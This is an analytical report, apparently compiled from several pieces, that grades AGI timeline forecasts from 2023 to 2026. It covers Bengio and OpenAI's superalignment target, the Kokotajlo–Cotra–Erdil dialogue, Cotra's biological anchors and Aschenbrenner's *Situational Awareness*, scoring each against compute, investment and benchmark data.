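His other statements that year sound more urgent than this range. In June, Bengio (2023) wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that many experts thought superhuman abilities could arrive in a few years, "but it could also be decades". By October, the caveat was missing from the summary of his article on the Journal of Democracy's *Yoshua Bengio* page, which stated that such AI "could emerge within the next few years". A 5% chance justifies "could", but many readers would have taken the sentence to mean a much higher chance.

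### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, contains the clearest date of any of the main documents of that year. The company believed that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, "could arrive this decade". It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to align such a system, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast scale.

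OpenAI set the four years as a deadline for the work, not as a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. It gave no probability and acknowledged in a footnote "a lot of uncertainty" about the speed of progress. Elsewhere, in a passage McKay quotes in *The Paradox of OpenAI's Superintelligence Alignment Initiative*, OpenAI called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left, so no team of that name is now working to the original July 2027 deadline.

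| Statement | What it contains about timing |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No arrival date; asks for a six-month pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No date, and none needed |
| Hinton, May 2023 | 5 to 20 years, without ruling out one year or 100 |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence possible by the end of the decade |
| Bengio, August 2023 | 90% between 2028 and 2043 |
| MIRI, January 2024 | "Soon", with a staff median of about 2032 in a footnote |

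OpenAI's announcement mentions new institutions for governance, but it is mainly a recruitment notice for technical researchers. The two appeals with the most signatures gave no dates. People who turned to governance in 2023 could agree with all of these documents without believing that AGI would arrive by 2026.

### The three-way dialogue of November 2023

People who forecast much earlier dates were also arguing in public. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, is a three-hour written conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (of the foundation Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch AI). All three forecast the year in which AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. The question was about ability, so slow adoption by employers would not count against an early date.

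The median forecasts were roughly 2027 for Kokotajlo (4 years away at the time), 2036 for Cotra (13 years) and 2063 for Erdil (40 years). All three were answering the same question, so very little of this gap comes from differences in definition.

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same type of forecasting model. It estimates how much computing power is needed to train transformative AI, treats better algorithms as a reduction in that amount, and predicts when somebody will have enough. Kokotajlo thought less computing power was needed than Cotra did. Cotra noted that AI was still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and at coping with strange or hostile inputs. She didn't think these weaknesses would stop AI from becoming transformative, but expected that dealing with them would take bigger models or a lot of tedious engineering. Kokotajlo expected AI to do much of that engineering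 itself.

They also disagreed about how much could happen while companies could still scale up simply by spending more, as they could in 2023. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which further growth would depend on building chip factories and data centres. She gave about a 25% chance that AI would reach the milestone before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. As Cotra pointed out, the gap between 25% and 50% amounts to a single bit of evidence, which favours one side by two to one. That difference produced a nine-year gap between their medians because anyone who expects AI to miss the milestone in that period expects a much longer wait.

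Erdil and Cotra thought Kokotajlo left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for that. Erdil would correct for this by multiplying the whole forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans, where people imagine a series of steps, and not to trends. He said people don't halve the slope of a steady rise in computing power to allow for delays. He therefore stretched only his fastest scenarios. He could easily imagine the milestone in 2025, so he doubled the wait and said 2027.

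Erdil's median, 40 years away, was so late because he doubted the model itself. It was a compromise between a forecast like Cotra's and near-total uncertainty. He gave a 50% chance that a model of this kind captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and defaulted to very long waits. He gave a one-in-three chance to more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance to more than 175.

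### How their nearer-term expectations look now

Two milestones that Erdil expected in the meantime arrived three to four times as fast as he forecast. He thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and that individual AI companies might be earning around $30 billion a year in ten. AI won gold after 20 months. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, so at least one of them had passed $30 billion in under three years.

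He also said he would move substantially toward Cotra's view if, in 2025, an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour. GPT-6 Astra's 2026 results on unfamiliar games, described earlier, come fairly close to this, though those games don't test reactions.

By early 2025 Erdil had shortened his median forecast for the automation of remote work from 40 years away to 30. In a follow-up comment to Habryka and colleagues, he explained that he hadn't shortened it further because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected. *2025 in AI predictions* records that later that year he put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at around 30%.

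Cotra underestimated AI progress in one respect and overestimated it in another. In late 2023 she had begun funding new tests of AI agents, which she expected to stay useful for two to three years. By early 2025 AI was improving fast enough that they looked likely to last only half that long. But she had also expected an agent that could book her flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, and there wasn't one. Her forecast moved to about halfway between her old one and Kokotajlo's on a ratio scale, or roughly 2031.

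Kokotajlo proposed a six-stage scenario as a thought experiment, and each participant said how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 as the stages came true. The scenario ran about a year faster than his median forecast. The other participants complained that the stages were too vague to judge.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
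| 1. A better model than GPT-4, able to operate a computer | Early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. The model becomes a popular general-purpose agent | Mid-2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays some new games decently at once | Early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker; it reportedly doubles AI researchers' productivity | Mid-2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does almost all of its company's AI research | Early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
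| 6. Superintelligence | Mid-2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world was "roughly at stage 4", a few months behind the scenario. That is respectable for a scenario he wrote quickly in 2023, though stages 5 and 6 did not happen on schedule.

His stated probabilities held up less well. According to his table, around the start of 2026, a few months after mid-2025, he should have given AGI by 2027 a chance of about 90%. His published median at that point was the end of 2030. Either the real stage 4 was weaker than he had imagined, or 90% was too high.

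Kokotajlo's 2027 median also shaped his best-known work, *AI 2027*. Its timeline was close to his median when the team began writing, according to Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo also expected that within four years AI assistants would let him, a philosopher who doesn't code, run most of his machine-learning experiments without engineers. Erdil thought this would probably take more than fifteen years. The four years aren't quite up, but given what coding agents can do in late 2026, Kokotajlo looks likely to be right.

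### Dates that have come due

In 2024 Musk, who runs xAI, predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* rated this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk repeated the prediction with more confidence in 2025, saying that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". This time he defined it as AI smarter than any human at anything. As of 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks of the year left, no released system comes close to beating every human at everything.

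The forecasts of Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, are harder to grade because his wording varied. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years AI could seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. The leading models of 2026 give that impression, though nobody agreed on a test. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. Because 2026 was only the earliest date he gave, the forecast won't be wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

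In 2025 his company, Anthropic, went further than his statement that this could happen, writing "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's definition covers intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, the use of any software a person can use, work on complex tasks for days or weeks, and some control of physical equipment. AI has now reached that intellectual level in mathematics, but it is doubtful that it has done so in most disciplines.

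Other people made narrower predictions, which are easier to score. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The journalist Kevin Roose expected at least one AI company to claim it had achieved AGI in 2026 or 2027, if not sooner.

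| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Seems well educated in an hour's talk, in two or three years | August 2026 | Met, on a loose description |
| Musk, 2024 | Smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI "as early as 2026" | None | Too vague |
| McLau, 2024 | Millennium problem solved (60%) | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Taelin, 2024 | His company's AI proves theorems as well as he does | End of 2025 | Missed |
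| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025 | Smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Missed, barring a surprise this month |
| Roose, 2025 | An AI company claims AGI | End of 2027 | Partly met |

Roose gets only partial credit so far because Greg Brockman's remarks in September did not amount to a formal claim by OpenAI. The grades for 2023 and 2024 cover very few predictions, and those are a mix of medians, earliest dates and offers to bet, so a percentage would mean little.

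### Dates still running

Most of the named dates lie ahead.

| Who and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs (median) | 2027 |
| Amodei, 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks ("quite likely") | 2027–2028 |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | AGI (50%) | 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2025 | AGI "probably" | By January 2029 |
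| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind, 2025 | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses | 2028–2030 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Superintelligence possible | End of the decade |
| MIRI researchers, 2023 | AGI (median) | About 2032 |
| Cotra, 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs (median) | About 2036 |
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI (90% interval) | 2028–2043 |
| Hinton, 2024 | Smarter than people (50%) | About 2044 |
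| Erdil, 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs (median) | About 2063 |

Legg's date is the most important to watch because he has hardly changed it since the 2000s and attaches a probability to it. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% to "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If 2028 passes without AGI, the miss will count against him more than any miss above counts against the person who made it, except perhaps Musk's "for sure".

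### Habitual overpromising, or a year or two late

One explanation for the misses is that people who raise money for AI have reasons to promise it soon. In a 2025 comment on the dialogue published by Habryka and colleagues, Cotra wrote that some AI company employees had previously predicted AGI would arrive in the first half of the 2020s. She found this unsurprising, given their incentives and social circles. Musk's forecast fits this explanation well. In 2024 he expected AI to overtake people within about a year, and in 2025 he again expected it within about a year.

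The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists such errors from 1958 onward. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg hoped to beat human-level vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. Because the site collects wrong predictions, it can't show how often people are wrong. Its list also doesn't fit the financial explanation very well. The novelist Vernor Vinge had no AI company to promote when he expected superhuman intelligence by 2023, and neither did Yudkowsky when he thought in 2001 that a self-improving AI would probably take off around 2008 or 2010.

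Selection bias also makes the record look worse. *2025 in AI predictions* notes that people who make striking predictions about the next year mostly expect a lot from AI, and that nobody records who predicted an unremarkable year.

The more charitable explanation is that these forecasters expected the right developments a year or two too early. McLau's prediction is the best example. OpenAI solved a Millennium problem about nine months after his deadline, whereas the surveyed AI researchers' forecast was off by decades. Taelin's company missed his deadline, but other companies' systems now prove theorems far beyond what he asked for. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies a little over a year after Amodei's deadline, though "most" is less than the 90% he predicted.

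Being a year or two late is a larger error than it sounds when the forecast was for the following year. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra praised the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used trends in computing power to predict humanlike machines by about 2010. Erdil replied that if they came around 2037, Moravec would have underestimated the wait by a factor of about two. Measured the same way, Musk's error is already serious and still growing.

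The charitable explanation fits the narrow predictions, whose events have happened, better than the broad ones, whose events haven't. It can't yet be tested for AGI, and never can be if forecasters may replace each missed date with a new one. Forecasters are easier to hold to a date when they give their reasoning. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who is credited on OpenAI's superalignment announcement, argued for 2027 from trends in computing power and algorithms, which anyone can check before that year arrives.

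## Compute trendlines and the automated AI researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner reached his 2027 date with a method that Ajeya Cotra had used in 2020 to reach a date in the 2050s. Both estimated how much computing power AI would need and when a company would have it. People already track most of the inputs, such as spending on chips, so anyone can check both forecasts part by part without waiting for AGI.

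### From compute to a date

Effective compute grows because companies spend more, a dollar buys more computation, training runs last longer and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Multiplying the yearly growth factors of these four gives the growth of effective compute. The date then follows from a division:

Years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

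OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, with about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Suppose AGI would take 10³⁵ operations with 2020 algorithms, or twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 3.6). Closing the gap would then take 12/0.56, or about 21.6 years. AGI would arrive in 2042, counting from mid-2020.

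Forecasters can estimate the growth rate from past records, but the amount needed is much harder to estimate because nobody has built an AGI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra based her estimates of the training compute needed on biology. For example, a machine as capable as a person might need about as much computing power as a human brain, and she could estimate the training compute from that. She used several such "anchors", including the total computation done by all animal brains over evolution. Others depended on how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. She weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability distribution, whose median was 2053 according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The worked example gives an earlier date mainly because it lets spending grow at the same pace for two decades, which Cotra's model did not.

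Many critics attacked the anchors, but the odd ones had little effect on the forecast date. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a version that keeps only the anchor based on a human brain planning hours to days ahead gives almost the same date.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of compute, so they had more or less foreseen the data-centre boom. They ignored the length of training runs, which has also grown. Their big mistake was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure is about 200%, which means that efficiency triples every year.

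The two models projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. This included a factor of 1.3 from algorithms, which implies that raw compute would grow about 2.8-fold. Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold growth in effective compute, with raw compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms contributing a factor of three. The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence. The worked example can now be rerun with each input corrected separately.

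| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only raw compute corrected | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030. Algorithms account for eight or nine of those years, and everything else accounts for about four.

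These corrected dates are not evidence that AGI will arrive around 2030, because the audit checked only the growth rates. Nobody has checked the assumed twelve orders of magnitude, though an error there matters less than it used to. If AGI needs ten times more compute than assumed, it would arrive 1.8 years later at the old growth rate but only one year later at the measured rate, as long as that rate lasts.

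### Why the algorithm estimate was so low

Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving about every two and a half years, because she reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative AI and measure how much computation that took.

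That adjustment explains about half of the error. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, which would have put the example's date at 2038 instead of 2042. The rest of the error came from the paper, which measured progress at matching a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 that was an easy task, unlike frontier language modelling. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains.

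In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, so that a better figure for algorithms would have led to changes elsewhere in the model to keep the date respectable. Scott Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom with this input, because there was hardly any other research to use, and that rounding the paper's figure the other way would still have given a date much too late. The example supports his second point, since even a doubling of efficiency every year gives 2036. The reader answered that Cotra later found several other reasons to shorten her forecast, so a reasonable modeller could have reached an earlier date in 2020. Outsiders can't settle this, but Cotra had published her weakest input and labelled it as such, which people working backwards from an answer don't usually do.

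At least two critics spotted the problem before the data came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones, though he was mostly worried about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median, and ranges would have raised that figure.

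Eliezer Yudkowsky objected for a different reason. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. That hasn't happened yet, unless one counts the reasoning models of 2024, which still run on the same kind of network. He was right that AGI would probably come before the 2050s, since either deep learning would work sooner than Cotra thought or people would find something better in the meantime.

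### The 2022 update

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), published a few months before ChatGPT came out. Faster algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons. A reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year.

Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable AI would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought it only had to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because AI progress would then speed up many times over and the other abilities would follow quickly. She also decided that such an AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made training cheaper.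 And she found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated.

| Chance of transformative AI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | – | 2036 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |

Only the 10% forecast for 2026 can be scored so far. AI now speeds up AI research noticeably but not manyfold, so the event has not happened and Cotra's Brier score is 0.01. As with the other non-events, this is weak evidence about her accuracy. Readers noticed at the time that her figures didn't fit together well, since she gave 10% to the four years up to 2026, only 5% to the next four and then 20% to the six after that. One reader suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028, and another tried lowering the 2026 figure to 5%. Cotra called the numbers volatile and has since moved them earlier again, both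 in the 2023 dialogue and afterwards.

Her forecast also left out regulation, which one reader thought could turn out to matter more than almost anything in the model.

### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team until spring 2024, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* that June and later founded an investment firm that bets on AI. He based his forecast on the improvement people had already seen in AI, rather than on the brain, as Cotra had. The essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. If he could measure the inputs that produced that jump and show that they would grow as much again by the end of 2027, he could expect a second jump of similar size by then.

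He counted three inputs:

- Training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold, for more than a decade.
- Algorithms had become more efficient at about the same rate.
- "Unhobbling" meant removing obvious handicaps that kept a model from using abilities it already had. Training on human feedback had turned a text predictor into a usable chatbot, and letting a model work through a problem step by step had made it much better at mathematics.

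He did not try to put unhobbling on the same scale, but thought its gains were roughly as large. He thought the most important gain still to come was from giving models more time to think. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning before it became incoherent, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like several months. An experiment with the board game Hex had found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If something similar held for language models, ten thousand times more thinking would help about as much as a thousand times more training.

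In total, Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of five. He called it "strikingly plausible" that this growth would lead by 2027 to an agent that works like a remote colleague and can do "the work of an AI researcher/engineer", which is also how he defined AGI.

By his estimates, GPT-4 was already 2.5 to 4 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 in effective compute. His threshold was five more, or 7.5 to 9 above GPT-3, compared with twelve in the worked example. His forecast therefore required AI research to take about a thousandth as much effective compute as Cotra's central guess, or less, unless unhobbling made up the difference. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, three orders of magnitude take about three years. Most of the gap between 2027 and the 2050s came from different assumptions about growth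 rates, which people can measure.

Aschenbrenner also argued that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude AGI needs rather than how many years. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4, gaining five in four years gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in each of those years. At the pace of Moore's law at its fastest, 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, the chance would be about 1% a year. Spending can't grow tenfold many more times, so he expected AGI either in this boom or possibly much later, and his most likely date fell in this decade.

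### Scoring "Situational Awareness"

The essay contains many dated figures, mostly rough ones. These grades are original to this report and use the essay's own wording.

| Claim from June 2024 | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 3.2-fold a year | To 2027 | On track |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year | To 2027 | On track |
| Largest cluster of about a million H100-class chips, drawing 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | Roughly met |
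| World AI investment of about $500 billion a year | About 2026 | Exceeded |
| One big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Missed as worded |
| AI beats PhDs in raw problem-solving | 2025–2026 | Met |
| The GPQA benchmark falls | Within two model generations | Met |
| A sombre mood in Washington | 2026–2027 | Partly met |
| A government AGI project | 2027–2028 | Not due, off course |
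| AI does an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Not due |

**Training compute and algorithms.** Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, close to his 3.2-fold for each. Estimates from mid-2025 put xAI's Grok 3 about 0.4 orders of magnitude above the trendline and some OpenAI and Anthropic models 0.2 to 0.5 below it. Companies publish too little to make such estimates for 2026 models. However, his best guess that effective compute would grow by five orders of magnitude in four years looks too high. Two trends of half an order of magnitude a year add up to four over that period, and Epoch's rates give 4.1. He reached five by allowing for an unusually large cluster or unusually good algorithms. If growth doesn't speed up, AI at the end of 2027 will have about an eighth of the effective compute he expected.

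**Clusters and power.** In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from 10 megawatts for GPT-4 to 1 gigawatt in about 2026 and 10 gigawatts in about 2028. The largest AI data centre today is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). It was planned as a gigawatt-scale site, which fits his figure for 2026, though SpaceX may not use all of it to train one model.

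The step to 10 gigawatts is more doubtful. Epoch AI expects growth in the largest data centres to stay below trend until late 2027 or early 2028, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* treats 10 gigawatts as realistic, but the firm evaluated many sites for it, so the capacity would not be in a single cluster.

He predicted the limits on construction well. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and natural gas to be the fastest way to add power. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of the essay, reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines and more than 250 gigawatts of planned gas capacity in the United States. Meta ordered ten gas plants for one site in Louisiana. Chips have been scarcer than his ranking might suggest, mainly because of a memory shortage, but he had named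 memory and advanced packaging as the likely bottlenecks in chip supply.

His forecast for total chip output also looks reasonable. He expected worldwide shipments in 2026 to equal tens of millions of H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter. That is a yearly pace of 8 million, which is within the range he gave for worldwide shipments in 2024.

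He put world AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026. The 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). Some of that is unrelated to AI, but even three quarters of it would exceed his 2026 figure for the whole world.

His two figures imply growth of 83% a year, which was almost exactly right. The same group of companies spent about $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to the AI Prophecy Index (2025), which tracks AI forecasts and grades them with help from AI. Spending therefore grew 84% in the first year and up to 79% in the second. He also expected total AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it is already close to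 that.

**Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. Aschenbrenner extended this trend "very naively" and estimated that a big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. At that six-month doubling time, $2 billion in February 2024 would become $100 billion only in December 2026.

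OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count, and Anthropic alone was at around $65 billion in September. So no AI company had reached $100 billion by itself. Microsoft put its AI business at $13 billion a year in January 2025, and the big technology companies don't publish totals that would show whether any of them reached $100 billion in 2026. The prediction as written missed. The AI Prophecy Index marks it as confirmed, but only by adding up the cloud revenue of several companies, and most of that revenue comes from ordinary computing.

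Aschenbrenner's revenue extrapolation did very well. The combined revenue of the two AI companies doubled about every five months between February 2024 and July 2026, slightly faster than he assumed. Todd notes that others made lower forecasts: superforecasters expected the two companies to reach $90 billion only by the end of 2026, and even *AI 2027* projected just $38 billion for the largest AI company in September. Aschenbrenner was wrong about who would earn the money, because he expected it to go to the established giants.

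**Graduates and PhDs.** Aschenbrenner expected AI to overtake college graduates in 2025 or 2026. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he also expected it to beat PhDs "in raw problem-solving smarts" by then. AI's recent proofs have made the PhD claim true in mathematics, but the evidence in other fields comes mostly from exams. The word "raw" also makes the forecast easier to meet, since it excludes everything a graduate does at work besides solving well-posed problems.

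**Benchmarks.** GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60%, against about 80% for people with a PhD in the relevant subject. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% within about half a year, and by spring 2026 the best scores were above 94%. He also predicted that every existing benchmark would be saturated by the end of 2027, and GPQA and MATH already are. This forecast was bolder than it now seems, given how badly professional forecasters in 2021 had predicted progress on MATH.

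**From chatbots to agents.** His most impressive prediction was that models would learn to think for longer before answering. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, three months after the essay. He had left OpenAI only that spring, so he may have known about this work, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* replies that the idea was not yet consensus inside the labs. Models can now also operate a computer and work for hours without help, two abilities he listed as missing in 2024. They still don't learn how a company works over a few months as a new employee would, which he considered necessary for a drop-in remote worker.

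Aschenbrenner expected the first frightening demonstrations of AI, such as autonomous hacking, to alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, and it limited access to the model. The National Security Agency used it while the government's cybersecurity agency had no access, according to the AI Prophecy Index. The White House drafted a way for agencies to use the model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. National security officials are involved, as he predicted, but nobody is in overall charge.

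Aschenbrenner next expected a national project by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. None of this has begun. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is described in the language of the Manhattan Project but organises the national laboratories for scientific research with AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also counted looser export controls against him, because the government had allowed Nvidia to sell more advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly reversed this loosening by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS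 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

Unsurprisingly, the political forecasts did much worse than the technical ones. The technical forecasts drew on years of data on spending and chip output, while his forecasts of government action relied on two analogies, the Manhattan Project and the response to Covid in March 2020. In both cases, the emergency was already plain to everyone when governments acted.

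Aschenbrenner's main claim, that AI research could be automated by 2027, still has a year to come true. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast also falls in 2027, so informed people still take the date seriously. OpenAI's public target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, just after Aschenbrenner's deadline. He gave no probability, and wrote both that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the error bars were large. If 2027 passes without it, there will be no way to say how wrong he was. His date could also be wrong even if his growth rates are right. Cotra's reasoning, by contrast, mostly held up, but one wrong growth rate threw off her date.

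### The objections of 2024

Critics of the essay mostly accepted the past trends. They doubted that the trends would continue, or that they led to an AI researcher.

The most concrete worry was a shortage of training data. Aschenbrenner raised it himself and saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large crawl of the web holds only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps at first, but the benefit almost vanishes after sixteen passes. Readers of Cotra's 2022 update had raised the same problem, since her median model needed about 22 trillion data points and one estimate put the public supply of text at 3.2 trillion tokens.

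Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the essay's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In replies to readers, Kannegieter accepted that better algorithms could reduce the need for data, but thought AI was still a major breakthrough or two away from abstract reasoning.

The critics were right that training on more text would bring smaller gains. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning. But progress did not stall. Companies had their models practise on problems with checkable answers, which supplied training material that didn't have to come from the web. This was arguably the breakthrough Kannegieter was waiting for, and it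 arrived the month after the article. Aschenbrenner had described almost exactly this solution, so he was right here, though he had presented it only as a reasonable guess.

Another objection was that straight lines on a logarithmic scale always end. This is true as a general warning, but it doesn't specify when the lines will end, and they have now held for two and a half more years. Alexander replied to a sceptical reader that extrapolation has a decent record in computing. He suggested that, if one knows nothing else, progress should be about equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or ahead of it.

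The growth figures themselves give better reasons to expect this trend to slow. Aschenbrenner projected that the largest cluster would grow about threefold a year while total investment only doubled. That can continue only while the largest cluster takes a rising share of the world's chips, which can't exceed 100%. The same limit applies to companies. One that goes from 10% to 40% of the world's compute can't quadruple its share again. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI thinks the top labs may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast total production grows.

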